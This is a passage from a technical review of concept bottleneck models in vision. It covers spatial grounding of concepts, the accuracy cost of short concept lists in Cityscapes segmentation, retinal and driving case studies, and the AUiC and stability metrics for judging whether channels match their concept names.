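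The CUB results show another limitation. EA-CBM's CTS there is 98.4, but its concept mAP is only 32.1. The annotated regions are body parts, so "black wing" and "brown wing" share the same region, and CTS considers only pictures that show the concept. A channel can therefore score perfectly by locating wings, even if it can't distinguish black from brown. The low mAP is partly due to the data, since many of the attributes are rare and no other model scored above 31.6. On a measure less affected by rarity, a picture with an attribute outscored one without it about 78% of the time, well above the 50% expected by chance. Still, when the "black wing" channel peaks on a wing, the location is far more reliable than the colour.

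### What freezing the encoder costs

Yan and colleagues also froze the encoder's last block, so only the concept layer and the classifier could learn. Losch and colleagues trained their SSB in a similar way. CTS stayed within 3.9 points of the full model in every case, but concept mAP fell from 99.4 to 63.4 on FunnyBirds and from 81.5 to 60.0 on MonuMAI. CLIP's existing features were evidently good enough to locate parts but often too poor to distinguish similar ones.

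On CUB, which has 200 real bird species and requires fine distinctions, accuracy with the frozen encoder was 75.5%, compared with 84.4% for the linear probe. It was one point below the probe on MonuMAI and 0.7 to 3.0 points above it on the other four datasets. A named layer on a frozen encoder can thus match an ordinary classifier when the classes differ in their parts, as they do in FunnyBirds.

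Some of EA-CBM's advantage over the probe must come from training the last block, which the probe leaves frozen, and from the extra information in the concept labels. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary classifier that also trains that block. The advantage also depends on the encoder. With an older, convolutional version of CLIP that has only a 7 by 7 grid, EA-CBM reached 54.3% on CUB even with the last stage trained, while the probe reached 67.1%.

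### Tying each concept to a body part

A channel for wing colour does not need information from the beak, and the architecture can prevent the channel from using it. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) assigns each of 293 CUB attributes to one of 12 body parts before training, including 39 to the wing and 27 to the beak. Another 19 attributes, for size and shape, may use the whole bird.

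The network divides the picture into 1,024 patches and, for every part $k$, gives each patch $n$ a score:

$$S_{k,n} = \frac{Q_k^{\mathsf T} K_n}{\sqrt d} + \log(g_n + \varepsilon) - \frac{\lVert \Phi_n - \mu_k\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}.$$

The product of $Q_k$ and $K_n$, divided by the square root of their length $d$, measures how well the patch's features match the part. The value $g_n$ estimates whether the patch lies on the bird, and the tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The last term lowers the score of patches whose position $\Phi_n$ is far from the part's usual position $\mu_k$. When $\sigma_k$ is at its starting value of 5 patches, this term multiplies the weight of a patch 10 patches away by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. A softmax over the patches turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the patch features is the only input for that part's attributes.

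Ramachandram trains the model so that the centre of each part's weights matches a keypoint, a single marked location such as the tip of the tail. Ramachandram also varies how many training pictures have keypoints. The test of grounding is stricter than CTS because the patch with the highest weight must lie within one patch of the keypoint.

| Pictures with keypoints | Accuracy | Peak within one patch |
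|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.4% | 8.0% |
| about 27 | 88.5% | 52.8% |
| about 54 | 88.7% | 60.1% |
| about 539 | 88.8% | 67.0% |
| all, about 5,394 | 88.9% | 70.4% |

This agrees with Yan and colleagues' result that a small amount of location data helps a lot. It also shows that the fixed assignment does little on its own. Without keypoints, every wing attribute still has to use the "wing" average, but that average comes mostly from outside the wing. The design is also built for images of one object in a fairly standard pose, so it would need substantial changes for street scenes.

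Ramachandram also tested how much of the accuracy depends on training the concepts and the classes together. Training the classifier only after freezing the concept scores lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 77.1%, and lowered a measure of how much the scores reveal about the species from 0.660 to 0.321. Randomly scrambling half of the concepts nearly destroyed the accuracy of this two-step model but hardly affected the jointly trained one. This is strong evidence of leakage, meaning that the exact sizes of the jointly trained scores carried information about the species that the attribute names don't cover. EA-CBM also trains concepts and classes together, so its accuracy could depend on leakage even if its maps are correct.

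### Matching parts to example pictures

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to extract parts of the image before predicting any concepts. The network then compares each part with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype has a small picture and a list of concepts, which a person can read side by side in a table. If $q_j$ is the weight that a softmax over similarities gives to prototype $j$, and $\pi_{j,c}$ is the probability of concept $c$ for that prototype, the part shows $c$ with probability $\sum_j q_j \pi_{j,c}$.

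If a patch of hair gets a weight of 0.9 for a prototype with a 0.95 probability of "grey hair", and 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.05, the weighted sum is 0.86, which the model rounds to "yes". The model passes on only these hard concepts, to avoid the leakage that soft ones allow. It also blacks out everything outside the part, so the rest of the picture can affect that part's concepts only by influencing where the part is cut out.

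The table also makes some errors easy to repair. Colamonaco and colleagues trained a model on pictures of coloured digits with deliberately faulty concept labels, and some prototypes had the wrong digit in their lists. Correcting those lists raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8% without retraining.

The evidence is weaker on real photographs. On CelebA, the model named the right combination of facial attributes in 83.0% of cases, one percentage point less than a standard concept bottleneck. The two performed about equally on CUB, but Colamonaco and colleagues treated each whole picture as a single part, so the result doesn't show whether the model grounds concepts in body parts.

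Yan and colleagues included this prototype model in their comparison and trained its segmenter on the masks. Its CTS was only 46.2 to 73.0, and its accuracy on CUB was 20 points below EA-CBM's. On all six datasets, removing the right region was less consistently effective than in EA-CBM. But the average extra drop relative to the controls was larger for the prototype model on three of the datasets, with a ratio of 15.2 against 7.7 on MonuMAI. Cutting out the parts seems to make the model depend strongly on the right region when it works, but to fail more often.

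### Spatial concepts without human masks

Two methods from 2025 replace the masks with CLIP's estimates of how well a phrase fits part of a picture. *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) makes 49 copies of every training picture, each with a red circle in a different position, because CLIP tends to focus on what is circled. CLIP scores each copy against a concept's name, giving a 7 by 7 map for that concept. The method then trains a 1×1 convolution to reproduce these maps from the features of an ordinary network, averages its outputs and adds a linear classifier that uses only a few concepts per class.

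Benou and Riklin Raviv's model, SALF-CBM, classified 75.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 74.4% for the original network with the same kind of final layer. It used 4,741 concepts, though, so the result doesn't show that a short list would be enough. In a segmentation test, its maps reached a mean IoU of 58.3%, against 55.8% for the best of six other heat-map methods. The version trained for that test used the ImageNet classes as its concepts, so the test shows that the maps can find whole objects such as a goose, but not whether they can find parts such as its beak.

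*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether concepts activate on the parts they name. The researchers cut each picture into patches, used CLIP to pick the most likely concepts for each patch, and learned one typical feature pattern per concept from the patches where CLIP rated it likely. A further loss makes the network's concept scores depend on the positions that resemble the pattern. On photographs of cars, the active area included the marked part in 71.6% of cases, compared with 38.3% for the better of two earlier methods. On CUB the improvement was smaller, from 65.3% to 72.4%. When they blacked out the part on CUB pictures, the concept's score still kept 79% of its value on average, so much of the evidence came from elsewhere.

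CLIP's weakness at telling parts from their surroundings probably limits both methods. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared pictures of the same class with and without a given part, such as birds with and without a visible tail. The pictures without the part had higher average CLIP scores in 40% to 50% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. These scores were for whole pictures, and circling or cropping a region may help.

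Kazmierczak and colleagues identified which components of CLIP respond to the object itself and gave those more weight. On ImageNet, this raised the chance that a picture with a given part outscores one without it from 49.5% to 59.6%, and lowered a concept bottleneck's accuracy by less than one point. However, they needed pixel-level masks to find the right components.

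## What a small concept set costs in accuracy

An image classifier can lose almost no accuracy when a concept layer is added, but it only has to give one answer per image. A segmentation network has to label every pixel, including those on thin poles and distant riders, from the concept scores, so a short list of concepts would probably reduce its accuracy more.

### Seventy concepts at different depths

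In 2021, Losch and colleagues placed their 70-concept layer at three depths in each host network and measured task mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images.

| Position of the layer | PSPNet | Change | MS-OCRNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified host) | 77.6% | | 79.6% | |
| After stage 3 | 76.4% | −1.2 | 78.2% | −1.4 |
| After stage 4 | 77.4% | −0.2 | 77.8% | −1.8 |
| After stage 5 | | | 77.3% | −2.3 |
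| After the pyramid module | 74.7% | −2.9 | | |

The bottleneck layer lowered accuracy by less than three points wherever it was placed. With the layer after stage 4, PSPNet came within 0.2 points of the unmodified network, although its later stages received 70 numbers per spatial location instead of 1,024.

Differences of about a point are hard to interpret because the paper gives only one result per network, with no spread over repeated runs. In another experiment, Losch and colleagues cut the batch size from 16 to 4 images to save time, and the unmodified PSPNet dropped from 77.6% to 76.2%. An ordinary training choice can therefore change accuracy as much as adding the concept layer does. The bottleneck networks also trained for 60 more epochs than their hosts, which could have raised or lowered their accuracy.

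The bottleneck's position determines how much of the network remains to process the concept scores. With the bottleneck after stage 4 of PSPNet, the network can still learn to combine concepts over wide areas in stage 5, the pyramid module and the classifier. If the bottleneck comes after the pyramid module, only the classifier remains, and it uses a 3 by 3 block of grid positions. That block is often too small for the classifier to find the saddle under a rider's torso, unless the host's features already carry that information.

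An earlier experiment went one step further. In 2019, Losch and colleagues also tried the penultimate layer, where only the last step of the classifier follows. Task mIoU there was 65.1%, compared with 72.8% after the pyramid module. At that point the score for class $y$ is just a weighted sum of the 70 concept scores $z_k$ at the same position:

$$s_y = \sum_{k=1}^{70} a_{y,k}\,z_k + d_y.$$

A weighted sum can express "metal and no vehicle parts", but not "metal or plastic, but not both". Classes with no dedicated concepts, such as traffic signs, probably lose the most accuracy.

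The 2019 study has two baselines. The published PSPNet weights gave a task mIoU of 78.5%, which fell to 76.2% after the 10,000 further training steps described earlier. Every bottleneck network was also fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, so 76.2% is the fairer baseline. Comparing against 78.5% would attribute the drop from fine-tuning to the concepts.

| Position (2019 study) | Host channels there | Task mIoU, 70 concepts | Change from 76.2% |
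|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 128 | 74.4% | −1.8 |
| After block 2 | 256 | 74.7% | −1.5 |
| After block 3 | 512 | 73.1% | −3.1 |
| After block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2% | 0.0 |
| After the pyramid module | 4,096 | 72.8% | −3.4 |
| Penultimate layer | 512 | 65.1% | −11.1 |

The two studies use different host weights and training schedules, so their figures shouldn't be compared directly. Blocks 3 and 4 in the earlier paper have as many channels as stages 3 and 4 in the later one, and in both studies PSPNet did best with the layer after the fourth block or stage, then after the third, then after the pyramid module.

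Compression alone does not explain these losses. The layer keeps 70 of 128 numbers after block 1 and the network loses 1.8 points, but it keeps only 70 of 1,024 after block 4 and the network loses none. A plausible reason is that early layers mostly encode edges, colours and simple textures. A single weighted sum of these can't detect a headlight and discards fine detail that the later layers would have used.

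### Shortening and lengthening the list

Losch and colleagues then kept the layer after the pyramid module and varied the number of concepts. They chose each set by hand, keeping the concepts that seemed most important for street scenes.

| Concepts | Materials | Parts | Task mIoU | Change from 76.2% | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 377 | 26 | 351 | 76.4% | +0.2 | 95.7% |
| 162 | 18 | 144 | 76.0% | −0.2 | 95.7% |
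| 70 | 11 | 59 | 72.8% | −3.4 | 94.3% |
| 36 | 6 | 30 | 65.1% | −11.1 | 93.3% |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 26.0% | −50.2 | 82.1% |

Going from 6 to 36 concepts raised accuracy by an average of 1.3 points per added concept. The gain fell to 0.23 points per concept from 36 to 70, 0.03 from 70 to 162, and close to zero beyond that.

With 36 concepts, pixel accuracy is still 93.3%, but task mIoU has already fallen by 11 points. Losch and colleagues conclude that performance is fairly robust to the number of concepts and drops drastically only at six, which is a fair description of pixel accuracy but too generous for task mIoU. With six concepts, the network still labels 82.1% of pixels correctly, but its task mIoU is about what a model would get by segmenting five of the 19 classes perfectly and missing the other 14.

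Going from 70 to 162 concepts raised task mIoU by 3.2 points, even though Cityscapes has no animal classes and Losch and colleagues describe the added concepts as mainly related to animals. The later layers evidently used the extra channels for something other than detecting animals.

The sweep also used one of the less favourable positions. With the bottleneck after block 4, 70 concepts matched the fine-tuned baseline, so fewer might be enough there, but the study has no sweep at that depth.

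### Replacing the concepts with irrelevant ones

If accuracy depends on which concepts are chosen, a list unrelated to streets should do worse than a relevant one of the same length. Losch and colleagues tested this with a bottleneck placed after the pyramid module, using lists of 6 to 86 concepts. In the 2021 version, they picked the relevant concepts by hand and drew the irrelevant ones at random from the other 291 in Broden+. The relevant lists gave clearly higher accuracy when they were short, especially below about 60 concepts, but the difference was negligible at 86.

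This experiment measured only pixel accuracy, so it is hard to tell how small the difference was. In the sweep above, going from 36 to 70 concepts raised pixel accuracy by 1.0 point and task mIoU by 7.7. At that rate, a gap of half a point in pixel accuracy could correspond to almost four points of task mIoU. The 2019 paper also gives two pixel accuracies for what appears to be the same 70-concept network, 94.7% in one table and 94.3% in another.

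They conjecture that a set of 86 concepts is overcomplete, meaning that it has more channels than the task needs. Later layers can then separate what the channels have mixed, as with AlexNet's rotated channels. If a "cat's eye" channel carries the sum of two useful host channels and a "drawer" channel carries their difference, the next layer can recover both host channels, even though neither concept occurs in the street. With only one of the two concept channels, it could not, and the choice of concept would matter a great deal.

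Eighty-six weighted sums can't recover all 4,096 channels after the pyramid module, but the network only has to choose among 19 classes, and the sums may well carry enough information for that.

Accuracy alone doesn't show how the network with 70 relevant concepts uses them. Its later layers may use the wheel channel, for example, as evidence of wheels, or they may use other information in the same 70 numbers, as a network with irrelevant concepts must.

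### The same control in image classifiers

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a more extreme version of the control by replacing an image classifier's concepts with random strings of letters. A vision-language model scores each concept by how well its text matches the picture, so even a meaningless string gets a score.

When the concept layer and the classifier were both linear, the random strings made almost no difference. On ImageNet100, a set of 100 object classes, such a model still got more than 85% of pictures right. Tapli and colleagues explain this with a line of algebra. If $x$ holds the host's features, $W_c$ the weights of the concept layer and $W_f$ those of the classifier, the class scores are

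$$W_f(W_c\,x) = (W_f W_c)\,x,$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier on $x$. They conclude that the concept layer is redundant. That is only true if the list is long enough. When $W_c$ has many independent rows, some choice of $W_f$ can reproduce nearly any linear classifier, whatever the names of the concepts. When it has six rows, most of $x$ is lost and the choice of rows matters. This fits the pattern that Losch and colleagues found on street scenes, where the concept layer is also linear but the layers after it are not.

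To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU inside the concept layer. Replacing relevant concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, from about 85% to around 60%. They take this as evidence that predictions now depend on the concepts. The dependence is only partial. Guessing would give 1% accuracy, so the 60% reached with random strings shows that much of the information still passes through channels whose labels are meaningless.

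### Retinal scans

Other tasks give an idea of when a short concept list is enough. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses three-dimensional retinal scans to recommend how urgently a patient needs to see a specialist. One network labels every point of the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and faults in the image. A second network receives only the resulting map of labels and chooses among four referral decisions.

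The system made the wrong decision for 5.5% of 997 test patients. A network with nearly the same architecture as the second stage, trained directly on the raw scans, had the same error rate, so reducing each scan to 15 kinds of tissue did not measurably lower accuracy. The two best of the eight human experts got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong when they used the scan alone.

However, the test was not sensitive enough to detect a one-percentage-point increase in error. De Fauw and colleagues calculated that only error rates below 3.9% or above 7.3% would differ significantly from 5.5%. The two-stage system also averaged 25 predictions, from every pairing of five segmentation networks with five classifiers, while the direct network averaged five. Disagreement among the five segmentation maps can also show how uncertain the label of an ambiguous region is, which a single map of hard labels cannot do.

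The 15 classes were sufficient largely because specialists had chosen them to distinguish every diagnosis relevant to referral. De Fauw and colleagues warn that such a map may lack necessary information in other uses, and suggest giving each point several labels or adding channels with continuous values. *The Classification of Common Macular Diseases Using Deep Learning* reports that a classifier did worse on scans in which each retinal layer was a patch of uniform colour than on scans that kept the texture and added clear boundaries, apparently because the uniform patches discarded too much information.

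The retinal system could also be adapted to a different scanner by retraining only its segmentation network, an advantage that a single accuracy figure doesn't capture. On scans from another manufacturer's device, the system's error rate was 46.6%. After De Fauw and colleagues retrained the segmentation network with 152 additional scans, the error rate fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients). The second network needed no new referral labels because its input still showed the same 15 kinds of tissue.

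### Driving

A short list of concepts can even improve performance. In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained networks to steer a car in a simulator. The driving network received a segmentation map, the car's speed and a navigation command, but not the camera image. A drive counted as successful if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

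The researchers first used perfect maps from the simulator and removed classes step by step. Seven classes worked better than fourteen in light, medium and heavy traffic. Dropping the sidewalk left six classes (road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light) and changed little in empty and regular traffic. Merging lane markings into the road left five classes and cut the overall success rate from 67% to 29%.

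That last step removed one class out of six, and perfect segmentation of the other five could not make up for it. A single missing concept can therefore make a concept list fail, and the length of the list doesn't show whether one is missing. The Cityscapes list may have such gaps, since it has no concepts specific to traffic lights or fences.

Behl and colleagues found that six classes again matched or beat fourteen when a network predicted the maps. Over five training runs each, a six-class system had an average success rate of 58.0%, compared with 25.6% for a standard network that drives from the camera picture. They suggest that classes such as fence and vegetation make it harder for the driving network to find the features that matter. A network trained on only about ten hours of driving can easily learn details that are irrelevant in the test, which used a new town and new weather.

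The six-class system also learned from segmentation labels, so comparing it with the camera-based network doesn't isolate the effect of the bottleneck. Its classes are also whole objects, which Losch and colleagues deliberately excluded from their concept list. Still, the result makes it less surprising that some bottlenecks don't reduce accuracy.

The classifiers of Koh and colleagues fit the same pattern. For knee x-rays, ten clinical findings were enough, and the average error in the severity grade was slightly lower with the bottleneck (0.418) than without it (0.441). Radiologists use these findings to assign the grade, so the list was already nearly complete. The bird classifier lost some accuracy even with 112 attributes. The standard network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 19.9%. Training the concepts first and the classifier afterwards,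 as in an SSB, raised the error to 24.3%.

The standard network's 17.5% error is a slightly lenient baseline because that network was trained without the attribute labels. When Koh and colleagues had it learn the attributes as a side task, without forcing its answer through them, its error fell to 16.2%. Since the labels help by themselves, the bottleneck lowers accuracy more than a comparison with the 17.5% baseline suggests.

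### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of list length mostly concern classifiers. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) retrains several models on random subsets of the concepts for CUB and CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. It reports that models that weigh concept values became more accurate as the list grew, while models that combine concepts with Boolean rules, such as "wheel AND NOT saddle", became less accurate. One wrong concept value can overturn such a rule, and a longer list gives more chances for an error. Anyone who wants predictions that read like rules therefore has a reason to keep the list short even when annotations are plentiful.

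For videos, *Concepts in Motion* (2025) likewise notes that very short concept lists limit accuracy, while very long ones can add noise if the concepts are similar or irrelevant. When a language model wrote five different lists for the same task, accuracy varied only moderately.

The relevance of the concepts matters more when a model uses few of them. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* compares classifiers that use about five concepts per class, and the one that took its concepts from a generic vocabulary consistently performed badly. Models that learn their concepts can need fewer of them. *AnyBottle* (2026) needed at most 27 to reach 90% of its full accuracy on three datasets.

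Newer vision networks seem to reduce the cost for classifiers. Tapli and colleagues trained bottlenecks on four of them with concept scores from four vision-language models, and compared each with a linear probe on the same network. These are the accuracies on ImageNet100:

| Vision network | Linear probe | Best bottleneck | Worst bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.3% | 90.1% | 85.6% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% |
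| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 96.1% | 93.6% |

The best bottleneck on each of the three newer networks came within half a point of the probe's accuracy. The loss in accuracy can still be large on harder tasks. On Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, a ResNet-50 with a probe reached 47.3%, while the bottleneck reached only 35.4%.

None of these models produces a map for each concept, so their results are weak evidence about segmentation. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Cityscapes experiments on a newer segmentation network. Some recent work on interpretable segmentation avoids losing accuracy. *PiPS* (2026), for example, adds explanations to a trained network without changing its output, so it can't show what happens when a network has to rely on named concepts.

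### Finding the smallest adequate list

These results suggest a way to search for the shortest concept list that a given task allows, starting from a full list of relevant concepts with masks.

1. Measure the baseline properly. Train the unmodified host for as long as the bottleneck network will train, and repeat this with several random seeds. Then fix the acceptable loss in advance, for example one point of task mIoU overall and five points of IoU for any single class. The limit per class is there to catch an omission like the missing lane markings.

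2. Try the full list at several depths before changing its length. In the 2019 study, 70 concepts after the pyramid module cost 3.4 points. Going to 162 concepts recovered most of that, but so did moving the same 70 concepts to block 4, which requires no new masks and leaves fewer maps to read. If the full list misses the target at every depth, look at the classes that lost most and add concepts for them.

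3. Rank the concepts. A simple method is to replace one channel at a time with its average value and record how far each class's IoU falls. This underrates concepts that duplicate each other. If "car wheel" and "van wheel" carry the same information, removing either one does no harm, and a careless search would remove both. Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, address this for classifiers with the score

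$$\text{score}_i = \Big(\frac1N\sum_{n}\Big|\frac{\partial \ell_n}{\partial p_{n,i}}\Big|\Big)\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n} a_{n,i}\Big).$$

The first factor measures how strongly the score $\ell_n$ of the correct class depends on the probability $p_{n,i}$ of concept $i$, averaged over $N$ validation pictures. The value $a_{n,i}$ is high when the model predicts the concept with high confidence and the other concepts provide little evidence about it. A concept with a sensitivity of 2 scores 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 if the other concepts mostly predict it ($a$ = 0.1), which is less than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for a concept with a sensitivity of 0.5 that the others predict poorly ($a$ = 0.6). Sui and colleagues rank concepts by this score to guide a step-by-step search for a small sufficient set.

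4. Remove the lowest-ranked concepts a few at a time, retrain the later layers, and rank again. In an SSB, each concept has its own weights, so deleting one leaves the other scores unchanged and the search doesn't have to repeat phase 1. Stop at the last list that meets both limits.

5. Repeat the control with irrelevant concepts at each length, using several random lists and comparing task mIoU, not pixel accuracy. If the irrelevant lists also meet the target, either shorten the list further or find other evidence that the network uses its concepts as named.

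6. Retrain both phases on the final list and test it once on pictures that played no part in the search. For Cityscapes, that means searching on a held-out part of the 2,975 training images and saving the 500 validation images for the end.

Reducing the concept set from 70 to 28 in steps of seven, with three seeds and one irrelevant list for each relevant one, takes 36 runs of phase 2. This requires a lot of computing for a large segmentation network, but far less human work than annotating another collection of masks.

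## Measuring how well each channel matches its name

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its channels match their names, so Losch and colleagues introduced a separate score in 2020, the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC). It compares every channel's activation map with pixel-level masks. They wanted a single number from 0 to 1 that works for any kind of network and doesn't favour concepts that cover a large part of the picture.

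### Alignment mIoU

The calculation starts with one channel $k$, one concept $c$ and a cut-off θ. Let $M_k$ be the pixels where the channel exceeds the cut-off and $L_c$ the concept's mask. A bar over either one stands for all the remaining pixels. Alignment mIoU is the average of two IoUs:

$$m_{k,c}(\theta) = \frac12\left(\frac{\sum_x |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum_x |M_k \cup L_c|} + \frac{\sum_x |\bar M_k \cap \bar L_c|}{\sum_x |\bar M_k \cup \bar L_c|}\right).$$

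The first fraction is the ordinary IoU. The second, the background IoU, measures how well the channel's inactive region matches the pixels that don't show the concept. Both sums run over all images $x$ before the division, so false alarms in images without the concept also lower the score.

Losch and colleagues added the background because a few wrong pixels greatly lower the IoU of a small concept. If a mask has two pixels and the channel is active on one of them and one neighbouring pixel outside it, the IoU is 1/3.

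The wheel channel from the Network Dissection example shows the effect. It was active on 500 of 100,000 pixels. Of those 500, 200 were on wheels and 250 were on road. In total, wheels covered 800 pixels and road covered 30,000.

| Concept | IoU | Background IoU | Alignment mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 200/1,100 = 0.18 | 98,900/99,800 = 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Road | 250/30,250 = 0.01 | 69,750/99,750 = 0.70 | 0.35 |

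### From channel scores to AUiC

AUiC combines these scores for a whole layer of $K$ channels:

1. For each channel and each concept, try many cut-offs and keep the one with the highest alignment mIoU.
2. Match each channel to the concept with the highest score, and call that score $m_k$.
3. For every value ξ between 0.5 and 1, work out the share of channels whose $m_k$ is at least ξ.
4. Integrate this share from 0.5 to 1 and double the result, so that a perfect layer gets 1.

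As a formula,

$$\text{AUiC} = \frac2K\int_{0.5}^{1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb 1[m_k \ge \xi]\,d\xi.$$

The integral has a simple form. A channel with a score of 0.7 passes every ξ from 0.5 to 0.7, so it adds 0.2. In general a channel adds the amount by which its score exceeds 0.5, or nothing if the score is lower:

$$\text{AUiC} = \frac2K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\; m_k - 0.5).$$

AUiC is therefore twice the average excess over 0.5. For four channels with best scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the excesses are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Their average is 0.175, so the AUiC is 0.35.

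The integral starts at 0.5 because a channel can score almost 0.5 by never being active. If a concept covers a fraction $p$ of all pixels, such a channel has an IoU of 0 and a background IoU of $1-p$, which gives an alignment mIoU of $(1-p)/2$. For a concept on 0.1% of the pixels, that is 0.4995. Any channel can reach this score if the cut-off is high enough, and a large collection of concepts always contains a rare one to match it with.

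AUiC scores each channel of an SSB on the concept it matches best, regardless of the name it was trained on. If a channel trained on "hair" matches "person" better, its "person" value is used. Several channels can also match the same concept, so a layer of 70 identical wheel channels, each with a score of 0.9, would have an AUiC of 0.8, even though Network Dissection's count of unique detectors would be 1.

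The purity score of Alshami and colleagues can reveal such duplicates. For each annotated concept, they measure how closely every predicted concept agrees with it and subtract the second-best agreement from the best. They then average these differences over the annotated concepts. A concept whose two best agreements are 0.60 and 0.55 contributes a difference of only 0.05. The SSB's six wheel channels could easily score poorly on this test.

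### Hair, lampshades and wood

Losch and colleagues compared plain IoU with alignment mIoU on four channels of PSPNet's SSB after the pyramid module, using Broden's masks. Since they had trained each channel on a known concept, they could check the matches. These are the two best matches under each measure:

| Trained concept | Best matches by IoU | Best matches by alignment mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | torso (0.07), painted (0.06) | person (0.57), hair (0.55) |
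| Lampshade | painted (0.07), brown (0.06) | shade (0.58), lamp (0.53) |
| Foot | torso (0.07), black (0.05) | person (0.53), foot (0.53) |
| Wood | brown (0.07), painted (0.07) | wood (0.53), floor (0.52) |

The matches in the last column are clearly better. Losch and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since "painted" covers an average of 1,087.5 pixels per image and "hair" only 93.8.

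Size can't be the whole explanation, though. The background IoU is at most 1, so an alignment mIoU of 0.57 for "person" requires a "person" IoU of at least 2 × 0.57 − 1 = 0.14, but the highest IoU listed for that channel is 0.07. The two columns must therefore have been computed with different cut-offs or different ways of combining the images. Some of the improvement may come from searching for the best cut-off, which would also raise plain IoU.

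Alignment mIoU also depends on concept size and tends to favour small concepts. Suppose a channel is active on as many pixels as the concept covers, and half of them are correct. The IoU is then 1/3 for a concept of any size. For a concept that covers 100 of 100,000 pixels, the background IoU is 0.999 and the alignment mIoU is 0.67. For one that covers 30,000 pixels, they are 0.65 and 0.49. Only the small concept's channel would add to AUiC. Part of this difference is reasonable, since a channel can hit a large region by chance, but AUiC may underrate channels for large concepts such as road or building walls.

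Including the background could have caused a worse problem. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two sanity checks on 18 measures of how well a description fits a channel or similar unit. In one check they removed a random half of a concept's labels, and in the other they added random false labels until there were twice as many. A useful measure should drop in both. IoU dropped for 94% of the units when labels were missing and for nearly 100% when there were extra ones. Plain accuracy dropped for 24% and 70%, because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, and these dominate the result.

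Alignment mIoU was not among the 18, but one can calculate how it would behave for a perfect channel. If the concept covers 0.1% of the pixels and half of its labels disappear, accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.9995. Alignment mIoU falls from 1 to about 0.75, because the concept's IoU always counts for half of the score. It falls by about the same amount if the number of labels doubles. The background term therefore raises the score but does not hide large errors.

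### Channels with unusual outputs

Network Dissection marks only the top 0.5% of a channel's values as active. This fails for a channel that can only output 0 or 1. If the output is 1 at a fifth of all positions, no cut-off separates the top 0.5% from the rest. The cut-off can end up at 1, which no value exceeds, so the channel appears never to be active. In a 25-channel layer with such outputs, Losch and colleagues matched only 4 channels to a concept with Network Dissection's default settings, and 20 with their own method.

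Searching for the cut-off also helps with ordinary outputs. Losch and colleagues matched four channels from MS-OCRNet's SSB after stage 5, trained on arm, eye, ear and back, to a set of 40 street-scene concepts. Their method matched the arm and back channels to torso, and the eye and ear channels to head. Network Dissection matched arm, eye and back to leg, and ear to torso. Eye, ear and back were not among the 40 concepts, so head and torso were the closest available answers for those channels. Arm was among the 40, but the arm channel still matched torso better.

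Each channel is scored on the same images used to choose its best cut-off and concept, which makes the scores somewhat too high. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating a description on different images from those used to find it, as Fong and Vedaldi did in Net2Vec.

Any single cut-off also discards information. Oikarinen and colleagues tested how reliably each measure ranks correct descriptions above wrong ones for units with a known function. Correlation, which uses the graded values, averaged 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while IoU averaged 0.81. Their vision tests used labels for whole images, so the gap may differ for pixel-level labels.

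### Stability

A channel's alignment mIoU may be good only at a particular cut-off. For example, a channel might be strongly active on wheels and weakly active on headlights. A high cut-off leaves only the wheels, but an engineer looking at the heat map sees both. The later layers also receive both, because they use the raw scores without the cut-off.

Losch and colleagues therefore defined a second quantity, the stability $S$. For each channel, they keep the concept that AUiC chose and integrate the alignment mIoU over all cut-offs:

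$$\Delta_k = \int m_{k,c^*}(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

They then put $\Delta_k$ in place of $m_k$ in the AUiC formula and divide by the actual AUiC. With the same simplification as before,

$$S = \frac{\sum_k \max(0,\;\Delta_k - 0.5)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; m_k - 0.5)}.$$

This ratio makes sense only if the cut-offs span a range of length 1, so that $\Delta_k$ is an average. A channel whose alignment mIoU is 0.7 at its best cut-off but averages 0.52 has a stability of 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. If its alignment mIoU were 0.7 at every cut-off, its stability would be 1. Channels with 0/1 outputs get a stability close to 1 almost automatically, because every cut-off between 0 and 1 marks the same pixels.

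Low stability can come from a single extreme value rather than from mixed responses. If the cut-offs run from a channel's lowest value to its highest, that value can stretch the range so much that most cut-offs leave hardly any pixels active. Checking the distribution of the channel's values can reveal this problem before you conclude that the channel responds to several things.

### Cityscapes-Parts

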